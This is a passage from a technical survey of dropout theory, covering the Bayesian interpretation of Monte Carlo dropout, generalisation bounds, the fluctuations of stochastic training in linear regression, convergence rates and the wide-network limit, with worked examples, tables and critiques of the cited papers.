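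The dropout network had 32 ReLU units per hidden layer, a dropout rate of 0.15 and a small L2 penalty. The two references were a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network whose posterior the researchers sampled directly. All three fitted the function better with more data. The intervals of the Gaussian process and the Bayesian network widened in the gap and outside the training range, while those of the dropout network stayed about equally wide everywhere. More noise made the dropout intervals wider, but still no wider in the gap than elsewhere.

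A two-dimensional version gave the same result. The Gaussian process was trained on 500 points and a dropout network with 124 units per hidden layer was trained on 10,000, which gave them similar fits to the training data. Neither training set included points from a circle in the middle. The Gaussian process's predictions were less certain inside the circle, but the dropout network's variance was nearly constant, even though its errors there were large.

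The outcome also depended on the random seed. Over 100 seeds, the dropout network's mean squared error averaged 0.384 with a standard deviation of 0.156. When predictions from networks trained with different seeds were pooled, the intervals did widen where data were missing, because the networks disagreed most there. Networks trained without dropout showed this pattern even more clearly, so the useful uncertainty came from the separate training runs, not the dropout masks.

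These experiments are small, and most of the evidence about the intervals is in plots instead of numbers. The Bayesian network also used tanh activations, while the dropout network used ReLU. Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments are needed before fully rejecting the method. Still, the result agrees with what Foong and colleagues found in deeper networks five years earlier.

### Theorem and interpretation

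Under normal priors and normal noise, dropout training with an L2 penalty of strength q/(2Nτ) on the θⱼ minimises a variational objective in which the quasi-KL divergence replaces the ordinary KL divergence. This holds for any depth and activation function. Without the L2 penalty, Maeda's bound on the log probability of the data holds with the ordinary KL divergence. Both results concern the objective. They hold for the single-weight model, yet its masked outputs are far from the posterior.

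The masked networks can be interpreted as resembling draws from the posterior, and their spread as a measure of ignorance, but much current writing doesn't separate these interpretations from what has been proved. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, teaches that each masked run is a sample from an approximate posterior. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) describes dropout with an L2 penalty as implicitly optimising the lower bound. This is true only with the replacement divergence or with the mask as the unknown. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, also class Monte Carlo dropout as posterior sampling, but they treat ensembles of separately trained networks as the gold standard.

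The spread of predictions across dropout masks may still be useful as a rough warning signal, but this has to be checked on each task. A distribution over masks can also be useful without being a posterior, for example in PAC-Bayes bounds on the error on new data.

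## What the proofs guarantee about error on new data

The dropout penalty describes how dropout changes the training objective, but it does not by itself limit the error on new data. Limiting that error requires a bound on the generalisation gap, which is the average loss on new examples minus the training loss. New examples are drawn independently from the distribution that produced the training examples.

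For a single function chosen in advance, the gap is usually small, because the training loss is an average of n independent losses. But training chooses the function after seeing the data and may pick one that fits them by luck. Rademacher complexity measures how much room a class of functions leaves for this. Give each training input xᵢ a random sign sᵢ, either +1 or −1, and find the function f in the class that matches the signs best. The complexity is the average over all sign patterns of

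max over f of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ f(xᵢ).

Rademacher complexity is 0 for a single function, and 1 for a class of functions with outputs of ±1 that can reproduce every pattern of signs on the sample. For linear functions with weight vectors of length at most B, on a sample of n inputs of length at most R, it is at most BR/√n.

If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class satisfies

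loss on new data ≤ training loss + 2 · (complexity of the losses) + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

A useful theorem about dropout therefore has to show that dropout training ends up in a class with low complexity.

### Documents with words deleted

Strong assumptions about the data can give dropout a faster rate, and not only a smaller constant. Wager, Fithian and colleagues (2014), in *Altitude Training*, studied linear classifiers of documents with two possible labels. In their model, the label determines how likely each topic is. Given the topic, the number of times each word appears is an independent Poisson variable, a random count whose variance equals its mean. Dropout deletes each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − q. The counts remain Poisson, with means multiplied by q. (Ordinary input masking would remove all occurrences of a word together.)

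The classifier predicts label 1 if its score w · x is positive. Suppose label 1 is correct for a topic, and the score has mean μ and variance σ² on whole documents about that topic. Deleting words multiplies both by q, so the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation falls from μ/σ to √q · μ/σ. In long documents the score is nearly normal, and it falls below zero with probability roughly e^(−½(μ/σ)²). The error on whole documents is therefore roughly the error on thinned documents raised to the power 1/q. For μ/σ = 2.5 and q = 1/2, the classifier is wrong on 3.9% of the thinned documents and 0.6% of the whole ones. Squaring 3.9% gives 0.15% instead of 0.6%, because the rule is accurate only up to logarithmic factors, which the theorem leaves out.

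The theorem concerns excess error, meaning the error of the trained classifier minus that of the best classifier for thinned documents. Let ℓ be the average number of words in a document. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

excess error on whole documents ≤ (excess error on thinned documents)^(1/q) + 1/√ℓ.

Standard theory bounds the excess error on thinned documents by about √(d/n) for a vocabulary of d words. With q = 1/2, the bound for whole documents is then d/n + 1/√ℓ. If d/n is 0.01, the first term is 0.01, compared with √(d/n) = 0.1. The second term is also 0.01 for documents of 10,000 words, but it is 0.1 for documents of 100 words, which cancels the improvement. The constants in the proof make the bound worse. When all weights have the same size, the normal approximation alone can add 4/√ℓ, which is below 0.1 only for documents of more than 1,600 words.

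The proof also assumes that the classifier is not dominated by a few words. There must be finitely many topics, each reasonably common and clearly favouring one label, and a linear rule must be able to separate them almost perfectly even after words are deleted. The classifier minimises the number of errors, whereas in practice people minimise a smooth loss such as the logistic loss.

A low excess error is useful only if the best classifier for thinned documents also works well on whole ones. Wager and colleagues showed that the ideal decision rule is the same for both if a document's expected length does not depend on its topic. Deletion then multiplies the probability of any list of word counts by the same factor under every topic, so the label probabilities given those counts don't change. But the best linear approximation to that rule can differ between short and long documents, and with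 enough data a classifier trained on whole documents does better.

Their 2014 experiments fit this. On 1,200 film reviews with about 51,000 word features, logistic regression with more dropout improved faster at first and then levelled off. In a simulation with documents of about 1,000 words, deleting 95% of the words was nearly the best choice for training sets of moderate size.

### Limits on the size of the weights

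Most early bounds for neural networks assume that the weights are small. Gao and Zhou (2014), in *Dropout Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, considered networks with k hidden layers, in which the masks remove inputs and units in every hidden layer. They assumed inputs of length at most R and weight vectors of length at most B₀ into the first hidden layer. For every unit in the layers above, they assumed that the absolute values of the incoming weights add up to at most B₁, B₂ and so on. For ReLU and similar activation functions, the complexity of the masked networks is then at most

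q^((k+1)/2) · R · B₀B₁⋯B_k / √n.

At q = 1/2, the first factor is 1/4 for three hidden layers and 1/32 for nine. Gao and Zhou conclude that dropout reduces the complexity exponentially with depth. They report that an earlier bound in the DropConnect paper by Wan, Zeiler and colleagues (2013) shrinks only in proportion to q.

I think this overstates what dropout does, because the result depends on how one scales the masks. Gao and Zhou leave the kept units unscaled, so each mask also shrinks the signal to the next layer. Scaling the kept units by 1/q is equivalent to dividing every limit on the weights by q. The factor then becomes q^(−(k+1)/2), so removing half the units in a network with three hidden layers raises the bound by a factor of four. Neither version applies to the full network. The limits on the weights define the same class of full networks whether or not training used dropout.

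The bound also does not depend on the width, which can't be quite right. The proof treats one unit as representative of its whole layer, although each unit has its own mask entries. In an extremely wide layer, some unit's mask entries across the n examples would match the random signs by chance. A correct bound therefore has to grow with the width, though probably very slowly.

*A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) uses another method, PAC-Bayes, which applies to predictors that draw their weights at random. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution used for prediction and a prior over weights chosen before seeing the data. In McAllester's version of dropout, each weight is zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise equals θⱼ plus normal noise of variance 1. The prior is the same distribution with every θⱼ set to zero. The mask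 probabilities are the same in both distributions, so they cancel, and the divergence is (q/2)‖θ‖². The noise keeps the divergence finite, unlike in the Bayesian interpretation of dropout.

For losses between 0 and 1 and a constant c > 1/2 chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all θ at once, the loss on new data is at most

[training loss + (c/n) · ((q/2)‖θ‖² + log(1/δ))] / (1 − 1/(2c)),

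where both losses are averages over the masks and the noise. Take c = 1, δ = 0.05, 60,000 examples and ‖θ‖² = 10,000. With q = 1/2 the bound is twice the training loss plus 0.083, and without dropout it is twice the training loss plus 0.167.

The training loss in the formula is that of the noisy predictor, so these numbers may be less useful than they look. If the network has a million weights, a squared length of 10,000 means a typical weight is about 0.1 and the noise is ten times as large, so the training loss would probably be high. The reduction from dropout also has a drawback, since removing more weights usually raises the masked predictor's training loss.

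The earlier result of Arora and colleagues, that a small dropout penalty allows arbitrarily large weights, also limits these bounds. Suppose one input in 10,000 is (1, 0), and the others are (−0.0001, 1) and (−0.0001, −1) in equal numbers. These coordinates are rounded slightly, and every input has length 1. A ReLU unit with weights (100, 0) outputs 100 on the rare input and zero on the rest. Its mean squared output is 100²/10,000 = 1, so with an outgoing weight of 1 it adds only λ to the dropout penalty. If the rare input occurs once in a million examples, the weight can be 1,000 at the same penalty. Dropout alone therefore does not justify bounds that assume small weights. Srivastava and colleagues did cap the length of each unit's incoming weights in their dropout networks. The norm-based bounds can describe that combination, but the cap is then what limits the weights.

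### A bound from the penalty alone

Arora and colleagues therefore looked for a bound that uses only what dropout penalises. Their theorem covers networks with one masked hidden layer of ReLU units and a single output. As in their measure of co-adaptation, let ψⱼ be the size of unit j's outgoing weight times the root-mean-square of its output, now taken over the whole input distribution. The expected dropout penalty is λ Σⱼ ψⱼ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σⱼ ψⱼ is at most √(m Σⱼ ψⱼ²), so at a fixed width a small penalty keeps this sum small. The networks for which Σⱼ ψⱼ is at most α have a complexity of at most

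2α √(rank(C)/(βn)).

Here C is the second-moment matrix of the inputs, whose rank is at most the number of input features. As before, the ReLU must preserve at least a fraction β of the second moment of v · x for every weight vector v.

The proof first divides each unit's output by its root-mean-square and multiplies the outgoing weight by the same number. The absolute values of the new outgoing weights sum to at most α, so the network can match random signs at most 2α times as well as the best single unit with root-mean-square 1. By the condition on β, the sum v · x that such a unit receives has a mean square of at most 1/β. The ReLU never enlarges differences, so the proof can drop it by a standard lemma. This leaves the class of linear functions with a mean square of at most 1/β, whose complexity is at most √(rank(C)/(βn)), however long their weight vectors are.

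In the example with the rare input, a unit with weights (−1, 0) preserves only one ten-thousandth of the second moment, so β is at most 0.0001 and the bound is at least 100 times larger than it would be for β = 1. The inputs that allow huge weights at a small penalty therefore also weaken this bound.

Arora and colleagues also proved a lower bound that matches the upper bound except for the factor 1/√β. For networks with Σⱼ ψⱼ² at most r, the complexity is at least a constant times √(mr · rank(C)/n). Since max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z, a pair of ReLU units can compute any linear function, and these networks include every linear function whose mean square is at most mr/2. A limit on the penalty alone therefore can't guarantee more for ReLU networks than for linear functions with bounded predictions, and in both cases the guarantee requires many more examples than input features.

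For raw images β is 0, and randomly flipping the signs of the training images raises it to 1/2. New images keep their signs. Such images make up half of the flipped distribution, and the loss on the other half can't be negative, so the loss on new images is at most twice the loss on flipped ones. Flipping therefore doubles the training loss term in the bound, and it also requires the network to give an image and its negative the same label.

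### Completing a table of film ratings

In matrix completion, a training example might be one user's rating of one film. The model and the masks are the same as in matrix factorisation. Suppose that an example reveals row i with probability πᵢ and, independently, column k with probability γₖ. Averaged over examples, the dropout penalty is then

λ Σⱼ (Σᵢ πᵢUᵢⱼ²)(Σₖ γₖVₖⱼ²).

This is the penalty for matrix factorisation with row i of U multiplied by √πᵢ and row k of V multiplied by √γₖ. By the same equalisation argument as for linear networks, the induced penalty is λ/m times the squared nuclear norm of the matrix with entries √(πᵢγₖ)Wᵢₖ. Statisticians already knew that this weighted nuclear norm is a good complexity measure for matrix completion.

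Let α be m/λ times the penalty at the minimiser and d the larger dimension of the matrix. If the true entries lie between −1 and 1 and no entry is too unlikely to appear, then clipping the predictions to the same range gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new entries ≤ training error + 8 √((2αd log d + ¼ log(2/δ))/n).

Real users choose which films to watch, so the assumption that rows and columns are independent is doubtful for ratings.

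Arora and colleagues tested dropout in 2020 on MovieLens, a set of 10 million ratings of 11,000 films by 72,000 users. The table gives the root-mean-square error on test ratings, averaged over 50 runs. For plain training it shows both the error at the end and the lowest error at any step. The lowest error favours plain training, because choosing that step requires the test ratings.

| Width m | Plain, last step | Plain, best step | Best dropout rate | Error with dropout | λ/m |
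|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.1 | 0.781 | 0.0037 |
| 70 | 0.832 | 0.790 | 0.3 | 0.776 | 0.0061 |
| 110 | 0.843 | 0.787 | 0.3 | 0.774 | 0.0039 |
| 190 | 0.847 | 0.784 | 0.4 | 0.772 | 0.0035 |

Dropout was better at every width, by between 0.012 and 0.014, although the table also uses the best of four dropout rates, chosen by test error. The last column is a rough check of the theory. The best λ grew sixfold as the width rose from 30 to 190, but λ/m, the factor in the induced penalty, stayed between 0.0035 and 0.0061. The highest rate tried was 0.4, so the best rate for the widest model may be higher.

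### Comparing new data with the dropout objective

*Dropout Training, Data-dependent Regularization, and Generalization Bounds* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) bounds the gap between the full network's loss on new data and the dropout objective. This comparison favours dropout, because predicting with masked units is harder than predicting with the full network.

Their proof requires the average masked output to equal the full network's output, and this condition fails when masks are applied below a ReLU. They therefore changed the procedure to "truthful dropout", which computes both the full and the masked value of every hidden unit and, half the time, replaces the masked value with twice the full value minus the masked value. In the earlier ReLU example, the masked outputs 0, 4, 0 and 2 average 1.5, while the full unit outputs 1. Under truthful dropout, these outputs become 2, −2, 2 and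 0 half the time, which brings the average to 1.

The complexity measure subtracts a quarter of the output's variance under the masks from each function's match with the random signs, so functions sensitive to the masks contribute less to it. A second term covers the possibility that the variance is small on the training inputs but not elsewhere. For one hidden layer of ReLU units, Mou and colleagues obtained a bound that shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n and assumes only that the outputs are bounded. In the worst case this bound is proportional to the number of weights, but it can be much smaller if the inputs have a simple structure.

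In the 2021 version of their paper, Arora and colleagues object that the dropout objective already contains the penalty, which does not shrink as data accumulate. The bound therefore makes the ordinary generalisation gap vanish only if the dropout rate falls like 1/√n, and practitioners usually keep the rate fixed. The objection is correct about the gap, but the dropout objective plus a small remainder is still a valid upper bound on the full network's loss on new data, and one can estimate that objective during training.

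Blanchet and colleagues prove that, for linear models, dropout minimises the worst-case loss under random distortions of the features, and they conclude that this explicitly justifies dropout's ability to improve performance on new data. I think that goes too far. The theorem does guarantee protection against some changes, such as features going missing at random at a rate of at most 1 − q, with the remaining values scaled up to compensate. But a model that has memorised noisy labels could have a low worst-case loss on distorted copies of the training examples and still do badly on new ones.

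Theorists can also analyze the training steps instead of measuring a whole class of functions, as Mianjy and Arora (2020) did for very wide networks in *On Convergence and Generalization of Dropout Training*.

### Whether the bounds are small enough to be informative

The bound from Arora and colleagues is too large to be informative for the networks they trained. Their task was to tell the MNIST digits 4 and 7 apart, using labels of −1 and +1 and about 12,000 training images of 784 pixels each. A network that outputs the right labels has a root-mean-square output of 1. This can't exceed the sum of the units' root-mean-square contributions, so α is at least 1. With sign flipping, the complexity term in the bound is about 46α√(rank(C)/n), which is at least 11.8 if C has full rank. Some pixels are always blank, which lowers the rank somewhat. The clipped squared loss is never above 4, and always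 predicting 0 gives a loss of 1. Bringing the complexity term below 1 would take about 1.7 million images.

The bound is no better for MovieLens. With 72,000 users and 10 million ratings, its second term is about 3.2√α, where α is at least the mean square of the predictions. If the ratings are scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and the predictions are accurate, the bound exceeds the error of always predicting zero.

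The quantities in the bounds are still useful for comparing networks. In the MNIST experiments, networks with a smaller α/√n also had a smaller generalisation gap. Arora and colleagues found a similar relationship between the gap and √(m Σⱼ ψⱼ²/n) in convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with dropout on the top hidden layer, although the theorem doesn't cover networks this deep. To predict the gap of a particular network, they suggest estimating the penalty on held-out data. If that data has labels, it can also be used to measure the error on new data directly.

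## What the random training steps add to the averaged objective

The penalty formulas describe the minimiser of the dropout objective, but each training step instead uses the loss of one masked network. Different masks move the weights in different directions.

### Weights that never settle

For linear regression with two masked inputs, a single training example x = (1, 1) with target 1, and q = 1/2, the dropout objective is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + w₁² + w₂², which is minimized at (1/3, 1/3). This is the two-unit example from the beginning with everything divided by three.

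If the mask keeps only the first input, the masked network outputs 2w₁, so the step moves w₁ towards 1/2. A mask that keeps only the second input does the same to w₂. If the mask keeps both, the output is 2(w₁ + w₂), and the step moves the sum of the weights towards 1/2. No weights meet all three conditions, because two weights of 1/2 add up to 1. At (1/3, 1/3), only the mask that removes both inputs leaves the weights unchanged.

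In this example, we can calculate exactly how far the weights stray from 1/3 in the long run. We work out how each mask changes the squares and the product of the two weights' deviations, which gives two linear equations for their variance and covariance. The solutions for three constant learning rates η are as follows.

| Learning rate η | Standard deviation of each weight | Standard deviation of the full network's output | Steps that halve the average distance from (1/3, 1/3) |
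|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.163 | 0.251 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.049 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 346 |

The last column refers to the slowest direction. At every learning rate, each weight averages 1/3 and the full network's output averages 2/3. But at η = 0.1, the dropout objective averages 0.45 over the weights that training visits, compared with 0.33 at the minimum. Reducing the learning rate tenfold shrinks the fluctuations only by a factor of three to five and makes training about ten times slower.

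### When the noise survives in linear regression

*Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model* (Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2024) analyses such training for any fixed set of inputs, with targets that are a linear function of the inputs plus random noise. Each step uses the whole training set and applies the same mask to every example. For small enough learning rates, the weights, averaged over masks, approach the ridge solution exponentially fast, so the equivalence with a weighted L2 penalty holds on average. The variance of the weights also converges, but usually to a larger value than the variance of the ridge solution.

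The fluctuations do die out in the exceptional case where the features are uncorrelated, meaning that their second-moment matrix is diagonal. The loss then splits into a separate part for each feature, so whenever the mask keeps feature j, the step moves wⱼ towards the same value, q times its least-squares weight, whichever other features are present.

Clara and colleagues prove that if instead every feature is correlated with at least one other and the second-moment matrix is invertible, the extra variance is at least a positive number proportional to the learning rate. In the example with the single input (1, 1), the matrix is not invertible and this lower bound is zero. Their exact formula for the limiting variance still applies, and it gives the values in the table when η is below about 0.005.

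The extra noise cannot help in linear regression. Clara and colleagues show that the ridge solution has the smallest variance of all estimators that have the same average and are linear in the targets up to a constant. Since the mask noise leaves the average of the weights unchanged, it can only add to their expected squared error. Wei and colleagues separated the noise from the penalty in language models and measured a benefit from the noise. That benefit must therefore come from something linear regression lacks, perhaps many different minima, with the noise affecting which one training reaches.

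Averaging the weights over all training steps removes the noise in the long run. The expected squared distance between this average and the ridge solution shrinks like 1/k, where k is the number of steps.

Random gradient masking also removes the noise, but it removes the penalty too. This method, which Clara and colleagues call simplified dropout, computes the prediction and the derivatives with the full network and applies the mask only to the update. They prove that if the second-moment matrix is invertible and the learning rate is small, the method converges to the ordinary least-squares solution with no remaining fluctuations. The derivatives of the full network's loss are all zero there, so every masked update is zero too. In the example, training stops as soon as w₁ + w₂ = 1, but the masks determine the value of each weight. This randomness is possible only because the example's second-moment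 matrix is not invertible.

### The limit distribution and its learning rates

The theorem by Li and colleagues that the weights settle into a fixed distribution needs a small enough learning rate. When converted to masks with the factor 1/q and a loss that averages the squared errors, the condition is

η < q²/s,

where s is the largest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix of the training inputs. Gradient descent without dropout needs only η < 1/s. The difference arises because a mask that removes nothing still multiplies every input by 1/q, which makes the loss 1/q² times as steeply curved. For the example, s = 2 and the limit is 0.125, so all three learning rates in the table satisfy it. In simulations, Li and colleagues found that the contraction behind the proof had failed at learning rates 2% to 44% above the limit, depending on the setting, so the condition is fairly close to the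 best possible.

The theorem also holds when there are more features than examples. Without dropout, the weights found by gradient descent would then depend on the starting weights however long training ran, because some changes to the weights don't affect the predictions. Dropout removes this dependence because every such change affects the predictions under some mask.

Two further theorems describe the distribution of the fluctuations. After long training with a small learning rate, the difference between the weights and the ridge solution, divided by √η, is approximately normal with mean zero. This requires every feature to be correlated with at least one other. In the example, the standard deviation of each weight is about √η/3. This approximation is accurate for η = 0.001, but at η = 0.1 it gives 0.105 instead of the true 0.163.

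At any fixed learning rate below the limit, the average of the weights over k steps is also approximately normal, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√k. With η = 0.01, averaging over 10,000 steps lowers the standard deviation of each weight from 0.034 to about 0.003.

Li and colleagues extended these results to training on one new random example per step, where the limit on the learning rate is much stricter. For 100 independent standard normal features and q = 1/2, the condition for convergence in mean square caps the learning rate at about 0.005, compared with 0.25 when each step averages over very many examples. The stricter limit depends on the squared length of a single masked input, which is about 200 here.

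They also used the normal limit to construct confidence intervals for the weights. The 2024 version of their paper says that these intervals cover the true regression weights with the intended probability. That is correct for uncorrelated features, but in general the intervals cover the ridge solution, because the averages converge to it. For example, suppose two features each have second moment 1, their product averages 0.5, and the true weights are (1, 0). With q = 1/2 and unscaled masks, as in their paper, the averages converge to (0.93, 0.27). The interval for the second weight shrinks around 0.27, so with enough data it will exclude the true value 0.

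### Convergence in networks with hidden layers

A network with a hidden layer has no single ridge solution for the weights to fluctuate around, and the available theorems are weaker. The almost-sure convergence proof by Senen-Cerda and Sanders covers deep networks with the squared loss and smooth activation functions that grow no faster than a polynomial. It does not cover ReLU networks, because the ReLU has a kink. *Asymptotic convergence rate of Dropout on shallow linear neural networks* (Senen-Cerda and Sanders, 2020) summarises the result as convergence of the weights to a set of stationary points of a differential equation, which describes continuous motion down the slope of the dropout objective. The slope is zero at a stationary point, so the point may be a poor local minimum or a saddle.

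In the same work, they found that the speed of training with dropout scales as qᴸ in tree-shaped linear networks with L layers. With q = 1/2 and ten layers, training is about 1,000 times slower. In a tree, a weight changes only if the mask leaves its route to the output intact, which becomes rarer as depth grows. These masks are unscaled. Scaling them by 1/q would enlarge the steps that do occur, but training would probably then need a smaller learning rate to remain stable, as in linear regression.

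The 2020 paper gives an explicit rate for linear networks with one masked hidden layer. It assumes isotropic training inputs, weights that start close to a global minimum, and continuous motion without mask noise. The distance to the set of minimisers then shrinks exponentially. For a single output, the rate is approximately

2q(1 − q)σ / (qm + 1 − q),

where σ is the singular value of the target matrix. Dividing by q converts this to masks with the factor 1/q, and the rate becomes 2λσ/(m + λ). With σ = 1 and q = 1/2, it is 0.18 for ten hidden units and 0.002 for a thousand.

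This rate goes to zero as dropout gets weaker because the slow part of the motion is removing differences between hidden units that cancel in the network's output, rather than fitting the target. These differences don't change the ordinary loss, so only the dropout penalty acts on them, and its effect on each unit is of order λ/m. Senen-Cerda and Sanders also calculate the keep probability with the fastest convergence, 1/(1 + √m), which is about 9% for 100 hidden units. This optimum depends on the masks being unscaled. With scaled masks, the formula gives faster convergence as the dropout rate rises.

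### Very wide ReLU classifiers

Mianjy and Arora proved in 2020 that training a ReLU network with dropout reaches a low error on new data, and they gave the number of steps this takes. Their network has one masked hidden layer of m units. The outgoing weights are random signs divided by √m and stay fixed, so training changes only the incoming weights, which start at random. Each step uses one new example, the logistic loss and a learning rate of at most log 2, and the length of each unit's incoming weight vector is capped. The masks are unscaled, and the full network multiplies its weights by q for prediction.

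The main assumption is a margin condition on the data. It requires that each unit can be assigned a direction of length at most 1 so that moving the units' weights in these directions, from their random starting points, raises the correct label's score on every example at an average rate of at least γ. A unit's direction may depend on its starting weights but not on the example. The average is over starting weights and masks, and a unit contributes zero if it is inactive on the example or dropped by the mask. A randomly initialised unit is active on a given input half the time, so γ can't exceed q/2 for inputs of length at most 1.

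Under this condition, let R be a quantity that is proportional to 1/γ and otherwise grows only logarithmically with the number of steps T, the width and the input dimension. If the width m is at least 2401R²/γ⁶, the misclassification rate of the full network on new data, averaged over all T steps, is at most

4R²/(ηT).

The expected error therefore falls roughly like 1/T. The network is so wide that no unit's weights move far, and only a small fraction of the units switch between active and inactive. This keeps the network almost linear in its weights, so the proof can use standard arguments for convex losses. It then uses Jensen's inequality to extend the result from the masked networks to the full network.

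The numbers are far from practical. For q = 1/2, the largest possible margin of 1/4, 784 input features and a million steps, the required width is about two trillion units, and the bound on the error rate is above 1. With ten million steps, the bound falls to 0.16.

Mianjy and Arora's rate depends on the keep probability q only through γ, which equals q times the margin of the full network. For a fixed γ, the rate doesn't depend on q, as they note. For the same data, though, halving q halves γ, which makes the error bound about four times as large and the required width about 256 times as large. The theorem shows that dropout doesn't stop such a network from learning, but it gives no reason to prefer dropout to ordinary training.

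A second theorem is about the masked networks that occur during training. With probability at least 1 − δ, their error on new data, averaged over the steps, is at most

12R²/(ηT) + 6 log(1/δ)/T.

Each of these networks has only about qm active units, which Mianjy and Arora interpret as a form of compression. The guarantee applies the mask of step t to the weights just before that step, which have not yet adapted to it. The theorem therefore describes typical random masks rather than a few that training has found to be good. But the guarantee is an average over steps, so it doesn't imply that every mask works for the final weights. The networks are also still very wide, with about a trillion active units when half of two trillion are kept.

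In their 2020 experiments, they trained convolutional networks on MNIST with dropout on the top hidden layer, whose width ranged from 100 to 250,000. In wide networks, the masked networks were nearly as accurate as the full one, even with 80% of the units removed and with masks not used in training. The accuracy gap was larger for narrow layers and high dropout rates.

### A term that grows with the learning rate

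At moderate learning rates, even gradient descent without randomness doesn't exactly follow the slope of the loss, because each step goes in a straight line while the slope changes along the way. One can correct for this by modifying the loss. For gradient descent on a loss L, continuous motion down the slope of

L + (η/4) · ‖gradient of L‖²

stays closer to the actual steps than continuous motion on L itself. The extra term favours regions where the gradient is small.

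Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, derived a modified loss for dropout. Their derivation covers networks of any depth with a single output and the squared loss, in which the mask covers only the last hidden layer. The modified loss has three parts: the full network's training loss, the dropout penalty, and

(η/4) · (average over masks of ‖gradient of the masked loss‖²).

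The first two parts form the dropout objective, and only the third disappears as the learning rate goes to zero. The average in the third part is the squared length of the average gradient plus the variance of the gradient between masks. The third part therefore penalises weights at which the gradient differs between masks.

*Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Dropout Algorithm*, a 2023 follow-up by Zhang, Li and colleagues, treats the variance differently. Its modified loss contains only the squared length of the average gradient. The variation in the gradient from mask to mask enters as random noise that continually moves the weights, with a strength proportional to √η.

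The two versions give different minima for the example with two inputs. At η = 0.1, the 2022 modified loss has its minimum at (0.32, 0.32). The 2023 version leaves the minimum at (1/3, 1/3), because the average gradient is zero there. The weights average exactly 1/3 in the long run, so the 2023 version is correct in this case. The variance between masks causes the spread in the table but doesn't shift the average. In nonlinear networks the noise could also shift the average, but the 2022 term is not right in general, because it is wrong for linear regression.

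Zhang and colleagues also bound the error of their random differential equation for networks with one hidden layer. The average of any sufficiently smooth bounded function of the weights differs between dropout training and the equation by at most a constant times η², where η is the learning rate. Without the equation's learning-rate term, the difference is at most a constant times η. The proof covers a fixed training time, measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so it doesn't determine the long-run distribution of the weights. It also assumes rather than proves that the second, fourth and sixth moments of the weights stay bounded.

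In 2022, Zhang and Xu tested their version by training networks with 1,000 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images at a small learning rate, where the third term hardly matters. Dropout and an explicit penalty with no masks both reached a test accuracy above 88%, compared with 79% for training with neither. To test the third term, they trained a convolutional network with dropout on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, first at various learning rates, then at one small learning rate with the term added explicitly and its coefficient varied. The best learning rate in the first set of runs was close to the best coefficient in the second. This suggests that a large learning rate acts somewhat like the added term, but comparing only the peaks of two accuracy curves is a coarse test.

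Rudoler and colleagues offer a more direct way to measure such effects. Their method can fit a penalty to the final weights, but it can also fit one to the difference between each actual update and the gradient of the ordinary loss.

### Flat minima and aligned weights

A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly when the weights move away from it, and many researchers associate flat minima with better predictions on new data. Zhang and Xu report that dropout led to flatter minima than ordinary gradient descent. They also found that the incoming weight vectors of the hidden units clustered around a few directions. Units with the same direction can be merged, so such a network is equivalent to a narrower one.

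Zhang and Xu's abstract presents both effects as numerical findings, although the introduction states them more strongly. The dropout penalty makes the clustering plausible because it favours units that are copies of each other. But most targets need several kinds of units, and the penalty's formula doesn't show which clusters training will form.

The clustering appeared even when the starting weights were of a size at which ordinary training leaves them near their random starting values. This does not contradict the theorem of Mianjy and Arora, in which the weights stay near their starting values even with dropout, because the theorem requires vastly more hidden units than the 1,000 in these networks.

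The evidence on flatness in the 2023 paper is experimental too. Zhang and colleagues derived a formula for the covariance of the mask noise that, after some rough approximations, resembles the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. They hypothesised that the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss is steepest, and so drives the weights out of sharp minima. Their measurements on fully connected networks, a ResNet and a transformer agree with this, but the approximations do not prove it, and the theorem about the differential equation does not cover flatness.

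In a ReLU network, multiplying a layer's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes neither the function nor the dropout objective, but it makes the loss 100 times as sharply curved in the outgoing weights. So if dropout training tends to end at the flatter of two such networks, the cause must be the training steps rather than the objective.

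## What remains of dropout in very large networks

The dropout penalty and the noise of the random steps both depend on the width m of the masked layer. Chizat and colleagues worked out what remains of both as m goes to infinity, for networks with one hidden layer whose output is an average over the units.

### The parts of one update

The full network in this setting computes f = (φ₁ + … + φₘ)/m, where φⱼ is the output of unit j times its outgoing weight. Take a single training example with target y. The masked network outputs F, the average of the terms (rⱼ/q)φⱼ, and one step of gradient descent changes the weights of unit i by

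−τ · (rᵢ/q) · (F − y) · ∇φᵢ.

Here ∇φᵢ is the gradient of φᵢ with respect to the unit's own weights. The learning rate is mτ, where the factor m cancels the 1/m in the output so that units move equally fast at every width.

The mask enters twice, since rᵢ decides whether unit i moves and F depends on all the mask entries. Writing rᵢ/q as 1 + (rᵢ/q − 1) and F − y as (f − y) + (F − f) splits the number in front of ∇φᵢ into four parts:

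- f − y, the ordinary step without dropout
- (rᵢ/q − 1)(f − y), the random masking of the update
- λφᵢ/m, the gradient of the dropout penalty
- the rest of (rᵢ/q)(F − f), which is noise from the forward pass (the computation of the prediction) and averages to zero

The penalty arises because the same entry rᵢ appears in both rᵢ/q and F. If the prediction and the update used separate masks, the penalty would vanish.

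Suppose every φⱼ is 1, the target is 0.5 and q = 1/2. The full network's error f − y is then 0.5 at every width, but the effects of dropout differ.

| Width m | Change from masking the update | Standard deviation of the masked output | Penalty part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | ±0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4,000 | ±0.5 | 0.016 | 0.00025 |

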